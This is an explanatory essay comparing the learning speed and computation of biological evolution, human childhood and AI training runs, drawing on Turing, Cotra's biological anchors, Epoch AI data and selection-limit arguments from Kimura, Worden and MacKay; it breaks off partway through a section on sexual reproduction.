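# Machine learning, evolution and childhood: how their speeds compare, and what parallel trial and error can change

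## Three ways of learning and four meanings of "faster"

Biological evolution, childhood and machine learning all turn experience into competence, but at very different speeds. Evolution took something like a billion years to get from the first neurons to the human brain. A child takes about two decades to become a competent adult, and an AI company trains a large model in a few months. People often claim that machines can compress both of the longer timescales because computers can run huge numbers of trials in parallel. A trial is one scored attempt, which can be an organism's life, a child's practice attempt or a model's output. Whether the claim holds depends on what "faster" means and on whether the three processes are similar enough for their speeds to be compared.

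### How each of the three learns

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and selection. Organisms differ, their offspring inherit many of the differences through genes, and some variants leave more offspring than others in a given environment. Biologists call an organism's expected reproductive success its fitness. A population can change in this way without any individual learning anything.

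This is slow because each generation is a serial step, an update that has to wait for the one before it. Suppose one organism in a thousand carries a variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring than their rivals. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so the variant needs ln(999)/ln(1.01), or about 694 generations, to reach half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is about 17,000 years for one small improvement, although selection can act on many genes over the same period. A population ten times larger, starting with the same proportion of carriers, still needs 694 generations.

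Evolution gives a child a brain whose broad layout comes from the genes and whose connections change with experience. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) divides early learning into observation and action. Through observation, infants at six months can tell apart the faces of several species, including monkeys. By nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their sensitivity to the others. They specialise in the sounds of their native language in a similar way between six and twelve months, and in both cases they learn without anyone scoring them. Children learn to walk through action, improving by trial and error as they roll, crawl, stand up and wobble, rather than starting by imitating adults. Later they also follow spoken instructions and imagine what they might do. A child does all of this with one body, in one order,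 at whatever pace the surroundings allow.

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units with connections between them, and each connection carries an adjustable number, its weight or parameter. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes training as function approximation: engineers want a certain output for each input, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An update moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

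$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, which multiplies its input, and that the right answer for the input 2 is 6. With $w = 1$ the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Training a large language model means repeating this operation on billions of weights. Each update can't be computed until the previous one is done, because the gradient depends on the current weights, so a weight update is a serial step, like a generation in evolution.

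Developers of language models use the procedure in two main ways. In pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of one half costs 0.69; a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts and receives a reward, and the updates make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The quantity to maximise, as Dupoux and colleagues set it out, is the average over many attempts of a discounted sum of rewards:

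$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ is the reward for the second, and so on to the last. The number $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The model's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released language models, documents both stages. The team pretrained the largest model, which has about 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens, and this took most of the computation. They then used RL to train five specialists from that model, for fields such as search and tool use. Each specialist acts in a sandbox or with a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes successful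 behaviour more likely. The specialists trained in parallel. The longest serial path took 4.7 days, and merging the specialists' weights into one model took a few minutes.

Only the RL stage is trial and error in the ordinary sense. During pretraining, a network gets a score on every token, but its guess doesn't affect what text comes next. "Parallel reading" would therefore describe most of this model's training better than "parallel trial and error".

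Unlike a child, a model also stops learning. Dupoux and colleagues write that it learns "essentially nothing" once a company deploys it. It can adapt to information in its input, but this in-context learning doesn't change its weights. Engineers can train it again, but Erden stresses that a network trained only on a new task tends to lose the old one, and that this doesn't happen when examples of both tasks are mixed together. So a network does best when most of its experience is available at the outset, whereas a child has to learn from experience as it arrives.

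### The child machine

The idea of teaching a machine like a child, and doing it faster than evolution could, is older than almost all of machine learning. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked how to program a computer to pass for a human being in a written conversation. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might manage it by hand in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. As a quicker way, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets."

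Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. In his comparison of this search with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to "Hereditary material", changes in it to "Mutations", and natural selection to "Judgment of the experimenter". He then wrote the sentence from which the modern claim descends: "One may hope, however, that this process will be more expeditious than evolution."

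He gave two reasons for this hope, both different from the ones people usually give today. They are about needing fewer trials, not running more of them at the same time. The first was that survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them sooner. In the example above, selection needed hundreds of generations to act on a 1% advantage, but an experimenter who can detect the advantage at all can discard the worse machine at once. The second was that the experimenter need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it.

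Turing assumed, "as a first approximation", that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. He noted that the parts of computers that resemble nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, but he treated this as a margin of safety against inefficiencies elsewhere. At a thousand times the speed, eighteen years would shrink to six and a half days. Turing did not conclude that the machine could be educated that quickly, and a human teacher could hardly have kept up.

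The paper also contains an early description of reinforcement learning. A reward signal should make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal should make the events before it less likely to recur. Turing had tried this on one simple child machine and taught it "a few things", but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching.

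In later vocabulary, his scheme has an outer loop, the slow search for a good learner, and an inner loop, the learning done by that learner. Experimenters still take part in the search. The K2 Team, for example, used small-scale experiments before the main run to help choose their learning rates and mixture of training text. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this is ordinary practice. Before training the model it will release, a company uses computation for experiments of various sizes, for generating data and for models that nobody outside will see. Since 1950, the tracing of causes has extended to the inner loop. A gradient gives a direction of improvement for every weight, which a random mutation does not. This is a large part of why a training run looks so unlike evolution, despite what the two have in common.

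### A billion years, eighteen years, three months

| Process | Wall-clock time | Multiple of a training run | Serial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, from the first neurons to the human brain | about 1 billion years | 4 billion | a generation |
| Childhood | 18 years | 72 | no agreed unit |
| Training run of a large model | 3 months | 1 | a weight update |

By these figures, evolution took about 56 million times as long as a childhood, and a childhood takes 72 times as long as a training run. The top row is the least certain, because nobody can date the first neurons closely. An estimate of 600 million years is at least as defensible as a billion, but a difference of less than a factor of two hardly matters when evolution took four billion times as long as a training run.

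The bottom row is firmer for models whose training time is public. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. A nine-month run would lower the ratio of childhood to training time from 72 to 24.

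A more serious problem is that the rows cover different jobs. The billion years cover only the outer loop, which produced the brain a child starts with, and the eighteen years cover only the inner loop. The three months cover one final run and leave out the earlier experiments and years of work by engineers. Dupoux and colleagues complain that these engineers do most of what ought to count as the machine's own learning. The 72 is correct as a ratio of clock times, but it is weak evidence about which process learns better.

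### What "faster" can mean

Speed can mean at least four things. Wall-clock time is the time that passes for an outside observer, however many machines run at once. The number of serial steps is the number of updates that have to happen one after another. The number of samples is the amount of experience the learner uses, and a learner that needs little experience to reach a given level of skill has high sample efficiency. Computation is the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, each of which counts as one FLOP.

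Suppose three bakers each want to find the best oven temperature for a new loaf, out of the hundred whole degrees from 160 to 259, and every loaf takes a day. The first has one oven. She starts in the middle, sees whether the loaf is too pale or too dark, and halves the range after each loaf. The second has a hundred ovens and tries every temperature on the same day. The third has one oven and a computer model of heat flow in dough. Assume two real loaves are enough to calibrate the model and the calculation takes a trillion operations.

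| Baker | Wall-clock time | Serial steps | Samples | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oven, halving the range | up to 7 days | up to 7 | up to 7 loaves | almost none |
| A hundred ovens | 1 day | 1 | 100 loaves | almost none |
| One oven and a model | 2 days | 2 | 2 loaves | 1 trillion FLOP |

The baker with a hundred ovens finishes first but wastes the most flour. The one with the computer model is the most sample-efficient but needs by far the most arithmetic. Wall-clock time can also change while the number of serial steps stays the same. An oven that worked twice as fast would halve the first baker's week, but she would still need seven steps. If the ovens were simulations, every loaf would require computation too, so a hundred loaves would need about fourteen times as much computation as seven.

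Real training runs also show that a model can use more computation and still take less time to train. In Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's GPT-3 used more than three times as much computation as GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research group EleutherAI, but trained in a sixth of the time (about 3.1e23 FLOP in 15 days, compared with 9.3e22 FLOP in 90 days). Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 and took five days less to train.

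The number of serial steps can vary while the data stay fixed. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, describes two models trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens each, with the same mixture of text in each phase. The first took 3.5 million updates and the second took 2.0 million. The difference comes entirely from the first phase, in which the first model processed about 2.1 million tokens per update and the second about 4.2 million. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training with much larger batches. Its larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, so it took at least about 350,000 updates, and the true number is higher because the batches started small. If such a run lasted 90 days, each update would take at most about 22 seconds on average. At that pace, a human generation of 25 years would have room for more than 35 million updates.

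Whether a child or a language model learns faster also depends on the measure. The model takes less wall-clock time, but the child needs fewer samples, and far fewer for language. Reinforcement learning needs many samples even by the standards of machine learning; Dupoux and colleagues call it "notoriously sample-inefficient". Comparing the child and the model on computation requires an estimate of how much computation a brain does while it grows up (the lifetime anchor) and how much all nervous systems have done since the first animals (the evolution anchor).

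With a hundred ovens, the second baker finished sooner and in fewer serial steps, but she used more loaves. This worked because no loaf depended on how another had turned out, whereas each generation or weight update builds on the last. Which of the four quantities does parallel trial and error improve in those cases, and how much worse does it make the other three?

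## How much computation evolution, a childhood and a training run use

Most later discussion of the evolution and lifetime anchors starts from the estimates in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when a company could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She reasoned that the computation behind human intelligence might indicate how much a machine would need.

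### Evolution: about 1e41 FLOP

For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at once and by the computation that each animal did per second:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The estimate uses 1e16 seconds for the time since animals split from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is actually about 1.9e16 seconds, and a billion years would be 3.2e16. Using either figure would roughly triple the total at most, which is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty in the number of animals.

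The formula uses nematodes as a stand-in for our ancestors. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of these tiny worms are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (connections between nerve cells), and Cotra assumed 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. Together, the nematodes alive now do about 1e25 FLOP/s, compared with 7e24 FLOP/s for seven billion people at 1e15 each. Humans were rare for nearly all of this history and tiny animals probably weren't, so tiny animals account for most of the computation.

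Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had earlier counted neurons instead. They assumed that each of the world's 1e19 insects has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes from about 1 FLOP/s in very abstract models to about 1e10 in the most detailed. They concluded that a computer would need between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, although the inputs they list multiply out to about 1e34 at the low end. A year at 1e34 FLOP/s comes to 3e41 FLOP, close to Cotra's total, and a year at 1e44 comes to 3e51. The two methods therefore give similar totals only if a simulation can leave out most of the detail inside a neuron.

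### A childhood: about 1e24 FLOP

For a single person, Cotra multiplied the human brain's computation, 1e15 FLOP/s, by a billion seconds, which gives 1e24 FLOP. That is about 32 years, the time she allowed from infancy to peak productivity. Counting only the first 18 years would give 5.7e23 FLOP.

The figure for the brain's computing speed is much less certain than the figure for the time. It is based on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 2 signals per second, which makes 1e13 to 2e15 signals per second in total. If a computer could imitate each signal with one operation, the brain's rate would be 1e13 to 2e15 FLOP/s. If each signal took a hundred operations, the top of the range would be 2e17 FLOP/s. Nobody knows which number is right,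 because nobody knows how much of what happens inside a synapse matters to thought. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) gives the range of estimates that Carlsmith found as 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s. A childhood could therefore use anywhere from 1e21 to 7e30 FLOP.

The ratio between the two anchors is a bit more secure than either of them. Cotra's figures imply about one operation per synapse per second for a worm and between one and ten for a human. If synapses actually perform a hundred times as many operations, both totals rise a hundredfold and evolution still comes out at 1e17 childhoods. Evolution took only tens of millions of times as long as a childhood, but at any moment the animals in Cotra's estimate were together doing as much computation as ten billion human brains. About seven of the seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of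 ten) therefore come from how long evolution took, and about ten from the many animals living at once, which let evolution run an enormous number of trials in parallel.

### Where training runs stand

According to Epoch AI's figures as of July 2026, the largest training run with a known compute estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5e26 FLOP. Developers seldom publish these numbers, so larger runs may well have happened since.

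| | Computation (FLOP) | In human lifetimes (to age 32) | Time at evolution's rate of 1e25 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 1e24 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5e24 | 2.5 | 0.25 seconds |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1e25 | 21 | 2 seconds |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5e26 | 500 | 50 seconds |
| Evolution since the first neurons | 1e41 | 1e17 | 1e16 seconds |

Grok 4 used about 500 lifetimes of computation and fell short of evolution by a factor of 2e14. The comparison with evolution is slightly unfair, because it counts all of evolution's failures but only the final training run for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. If xAI's proportions were similar, developing Grok 4 took something like 5e27 FLOP in total. Adding up every company's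 runs doesn't narrow the gap much either. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 1e26 FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Thirty runs the size of Grok 4 would total 1.5e28 FLOP, still nearly thirteen orders of magnitude below evolution.

The gap is closing quickly, though. Epoch AI puts the growth in training computation for frontier language models at about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. If that continued, the time to reach evolution's total would be

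$$t = \frac{\ln(2 \times 10^{14})}{\ln 5} \approx 20\ \text{years}$$

or between 18 and 24 years across the interval.

Growth of 5x a year almost certainly won't continue for that long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs are unlikely to go far past nine months, so Epoch says that computation could grow more slowly after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips. If nothing replaced that third, growth would fall to about 2.9x a year and the gap would take 31 years to close.

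Money is a harder limit. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would fall a millionfold and then stop falling, and that no project would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run. Even if the price does fall that far, a run that used as much computation as evolution would cost 2e8 times as much as Grok 4 did. Starting from the $500 million that OpenAI spent on its final runs in 2024, that is 1e17 dollars, or roughly a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. The figure of twenty years is therefore a fair description of how fast training has been growing, but not a forecast.

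### Energy

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 2e10 joules over a billion seconds. A rough estimate for a training run depends on how many operations a data centre gets from a joule. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do about 1e15 FLOP/s on 700 watts. Allowing for cooling, other equipment and chips running below full speed, 3e11 FLOP per joule seems reasonable. A run of 5e26 FLOP then takes about 1.7e15 joules, around 80,000 times as much as the brain. If the brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, the training run uses 500 times as many operations and about 170 times as much energy for each one.

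On the same hardware, 1e41 FLOP would take 3e29 joules. The Earth absorbs about 4e24 joules of sunlight a year, so one run on the scale of evolution would need all of that energy for about 80,000 years. Better chips could reduce this only so far, because erasing one bit of information releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3e-21 joules at ordinary temperatures, and a FLOP on a conventional computer takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 erasures. Even a machine at the limit would therefore use between 1% and 8% of a year's sunlight to perform 1e41 FLOP.

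The researcher Ege Erdil used the same limit to estimate evolution's computation without counting animals. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he began with the Earth's energy budget and a temperature of 3 kelvin, which allow about 1e47 erasures a year. He divided this by 100 because the Earth's surface is nearer 300 kelvin, and by 100 to 1,000 because each FLOP takes that many erasures. He then divided by 10,000 to 100,000 because real physical systems use far more energy than the limit requires, and by another 100 to 1,000 because most sunlight plays no part in evolution. This left about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. The billion-year total is 1e46 with his smallest reductions and 1e43 with his largest.

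Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this bound by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human body. They argued that the average joule of sunlight surely supported less computation than the average joule of food a person eats. Their upper bound was about 2e40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure, but the method they describe gives a much higher number. A body uses about 100 watts, so a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s gets 1e13 FLOP from each joule of food. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight gives 4e46 FLOP, about two million times their result. Their bound must therefore include other large reductions, and it is a weak reason to lower the evolution anchor.

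### Is evolution's total an upper bound?

Evolution's total of 1e41 FLOP matters as a worst case, though few people think anyone will use that much. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind variation and selection. Engineers with the same amount of computation could run a similar search if they had no better idea, and they can presumably search at least as well as a process with no foresight, so 1e41 FLOP should be enough. Cotra gave this about a 90% chance with the algorithms of 2020. She thought someone could defend 75% but didn't see how anyone could defend 50% or less. She gave only a 10% chance that evolution's total was the best guide to what training would take, and 5% that the lifetime total was. Most of the remaining probability went to estimates based on how the data needs of neural networks grow with their size.

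Her main evidence was that machine learning already needed less computation than evolution to reach a given level of ability. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 1e23 FLOP in training, which is less than evolution used in a second. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. This is good evidence that engineers are more efficient on narrow tasks, but weaker evidence that the advantage carries over to general intelligence.

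Evolution was also a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Cotra points out that the size of a population depends on how many animals an ecological niche can feed, not on how many a search would need, and that luck plays a large part in which animals reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom add that selection often works against intelligence because it has drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower maturation. Much of selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and evolution does not exploit the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. An engineer could avoid all of this fairly easily, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether doing so would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he cut the weight on the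 evolution anchor from 10% to 3%.

The most serious objection to the bound is that Cotra counted only neurons. A computer that reran evolution would also have to simulate the world in which animals evolved. Jennifer Lin, in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, listed three extra requirements: a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution searched, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to their surroundings. She thought these could make up a significant share of the computation, though she gave no figure and did not expect simulation technology to delay progress.

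The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested estimating the computation needed for two environments. The video game Minecraft runs on hardware capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a supercomputer capable of about 4e13. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these machines for a billion years would take 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, a few trillionths of Cotra's total at most. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose argued that only a simulation of every molecule would give a true upper bound, and arrived at 1e60 FLOP. This estimate allows one operation per second for each atom, far too few for a real molecular simulation, but it also includes an unexplained factor of a million for other organisms and the environment.

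Working out what doubling Cotra's budget would allow helps to judge where in this range a sensible answer lies. An extra 1e25 FLOP/s, spread over the 5e14 square metres of the Earth's surface, is 2e10 FLOP/s per square metre. A plot ten metres by ten metres would get 2e12 FLOP/s, roughly what a good graphics card can do. That is plenty for the physics of a detailed video game, but very little for simulating two million worms per square metre, each with its own chemistry and parasites. The bound therefore holds if intelligence can evolve in something like a game world, but is too low by many orders of magnitude if the biochemistry matters.

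Shulman and Bostrom think the low end is more plausible, because an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature, and researchers already train programs in very simple worlds. They may be right, but evolution's total was persuasive as an upper bound because evolution did produce intelligence with it. An estimate that assumes a simpler environment or smaller populations depends on a guess about what would have worked. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up trying to find the least detailed environment that would suffice partly for this reason.

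### The selection effect

Evolution might also have needed a lot of luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it arises on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. Any intelligent observers would still find that it had evolved on their own planet, just as they would if it evolved nearly everywhere. We can therefore infer little from our own evolution about how often the same amount of computation would be enough to produce intelligence.

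How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, far more observers exist, so the assumption supports easy evolution with almost no evidence from evolutionary history, which some philosophers find suspicious. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. A hypothesis is then no less likely just because it implies very few civilisations, and the evidence has to come from the details of evolutionary history.

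The selection effect does not apply to some of those details, because human observers could exist even if octopuses and crows had never become intelligent. In slides on the same subject, Shulman argues that octopus, crow and elephant intelligence was relatively easy to evolve from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Human-level intelligence may therefore be fairly easy to evolve too. But the final step, from the intelligence of a crow or a chimpanzee to that of a human, may have taken luck, or the flatworm-like ancestor may have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many specific ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but that under the self-sampling assumption it is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

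Erdil tried to put a number on the correction, using the economist Robin Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise. In that model, life has to pass through several hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. With $N$ hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a short time $T$ is roughly proportional to $T^N$. Hanson's median scenario has one expanding civilisation for every 1e20 planets. To turn a chance of 1e-20 into a likely success, one would have to run evolution longer by a factor of about

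$$10^{20/N}$$

With Hanson's central figure of six steps, that is about 2,000. With three steps it is nearly five million, and with twelve it is less than fifty. Running evolution on 1e20 planets side by side would multiply the computation by 1e20, so in this model a longer search takes far less computation than a wider one. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the evolution anchor from 1e41 to at most 1e47 FLOP.

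He also gave a reason why it might be zero. The hard steps in Hanson's model tend to be evenly spaced, about 300 million years apart on Earth. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, they appeared too quickly to have been a hard step. This counts against the idea that evolution got lucky in the last stretch from chimpanzee to human, but it could still have got lucky with an ancestor hundreds of millions of years ago. Ahuja and Schmidt caution that all of these numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model.

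### After the lifetime anchor

Training runs passed 1e24 FLOP by 2022, when Google trained PaLM, and nothing like an industrial revolution followed. So a childhood's worth of computation was not enough to cause one with the methods of the time. This conclusion depends on the estimate of how much computation a brain does. If a brain does more than 5e17 FLOP/s, even Grok 4's training used less computation than a person's brain does by the age of 32.

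Cotra did not expect 1e24 FLOP to be enough. By her measures, engineered products tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and a baby's brain may have built-in expectations about faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. She therefore set the median for this hypothesis at 1e27 FLOP, then raised it to about 1e28 because a company that could have trained a transformative model for a few million dollars would presumably have done so.

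Grok 4's training used 5e26 FLOP, which is less than that, but her figures assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have since become three times as efficient every year, five years of progress make each operation worth about 240 of the older ones. Grok 4's training then counts as roughly 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, which exceeds even the adjusted lifetime anchor. This is moderate evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because 1e28 was only a median with a long tail above it.

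The threefold figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast that transformative AI would arrive around 2050. Alexander thinks Cotra was right to treat computation as the driver of progress, and roughly right about spending and prices, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 1.3x a year, and it improved by about 3.0x. Effective computation (the amount available multiplied by the efficiency of its use) therefore grew by 10.7x a year instead of 3.6x. Over five years, that is growth by a factor of 140,000 instead of 600.

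Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for a transformative task because it seemed harder to optimise for. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the frontier than on easy ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Hobbhahn had correctly guessed that it would be faster, and had also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges. When the analyst John Crox put updated estimates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, the predicted date moved to 2030.

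This does little to support the evolution anchor, because evolution's total had little influence on the forecast. Alexander found that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days would barely change the forecast, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. The forecast's record is a test of the trends in computation and algorithms.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the anchors altogether. He argued that evolution and AI research use computation in such different ways that the total for one is little help in estimating the other. He expected new kinds of algorithm to make the calculation irrelevant. Defenders of Cotra replied that researchers usually find good algorithms soon after they get enough computation to run them, which would make computation the real constraint. Alexander sides mostly with the defenders, since no new paradigm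 has overturned the trends so far, but he credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI well before the 2050s.

Yudkowsky's more general objection has held up better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If computation is an imperfect guide to how two language models compare, it must be a much worse guide to how a language model compares with a worm. Nearly all of the operations in a training run go into producing outputs and working out how to change the weights, whereas nearly all of evolution's 1e41 FLOP went into the nervous systems of animals that were finding food and avoiding predators, and selection acted only on how many offspring they left.

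## How much is learned from each trial

An animal's life gives natural selection one number, the count of its surviving offspring, whereas a language model in pretraining gets a score on every token it reads. Information theory lets us compare the two in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so learning that an event with probability $p$ has happened gives $-\log_2 p$ bits. A coin toss gives one bit, and a roll of an eight-sided die gives three.

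### One bit per generation

The simplest limit on natural selection comes from the number of children each pair of parents has. If every pair has 16 children and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the 16 go on to breed. Picking two out of 16 cuts the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits. With four children per pair, it would be one bit. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses this argument to put mammals at roughly one bit per generation. Many mammals have more than four young, but which ones survive depends a good deal on luck. That one bit is for the whole gene pool, so it is divided among all the variants under selection. If one variant gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more, animals with only the first will usually outbreed animals with only the second.

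The geneticist Motoo Kimura had reached a similar limit much earlier. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, showed that a population gains information in proportion to its substitutional load, the fitness it loses while a better variant is still replacing a worse one. A short calculation shows why. If a fraction $p$ of the population carries a variant with advantage $s$, that fraction grows at the rate $s\,p(1-p)$ per generation, and average fitness falls short of the carriers' fitness by $s(1-p)$. Adding up the shortfall while the variant spreads from a starting fraction $p_0$ to the whole population gives

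$$\int s(1-p)\,dt = \int_{p_0}^{1} \frac{dp}{p} = \ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

The advantage $s$ cancels out, leaving a total load of $\ln(1/p_0)$. The takeover adds $\log_2(1/p_0)$ bits, which is the total load divided by $\ln 2$. Kimura put the load at 0.199 per generation, which allows about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated on the order of 100 million bits, or about 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

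Actual rates can be much lower than that. The variant with a 1% advantage in the earlier example took 694 generations to go from one in a thousand to half the population. That increase amounts to nine bits, or 0.013 bits per generation.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first published in 1995. He counts only information that shows up in an organism's body or behaviour. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. It also gains one bit if the spread of body weights around 50 kg narrows from 10 kg to 5 kg. With $n$ children per pair, he puts the long-term limit at $\log_2(n/2)$ bits per generation, the same as in the argument from counting children. That total covers the immune system, the limbs and everything else, so he expects the brain's share to be less than one bit. Worden says his derivation covers sexual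 reproduction but concedes it isn't mathematically rigorous.

### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion in 1999, using a model that Worden describes in detail. In the model, a genome has $G$ positions, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and then the less fit half dies.

If a genome has 10,000 positions, each set to good or bad at random, individuals have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the half of the population with the fewest good positions raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 positions. If each child is a copy of a single parent, gains like this can't continue, because the survivors soon descend from a few lineages and are genetically similar. MacKay found that such a population gains only about one bit per generation.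 But if each child gets a random mixture of two parents' genomes, the mixing restores most of the variation, and selection can raise the average again. The gain per generation is then of order $\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ is the number of positions. The gain shrinks as fewer bad positions remain, but in a large enough population all 10,000 would be good after about 250 generations, an average gain of 20 per generation. For a genome of $10^8$ bits, the rate would be on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

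The underlying reason, according to Neher, Shraiman and Fisher's *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (2011), is that sex can combine beneficial mutations that arose in different individuals. Without sex, two such mutations can spread through a population together only if both arise in the same lineage.

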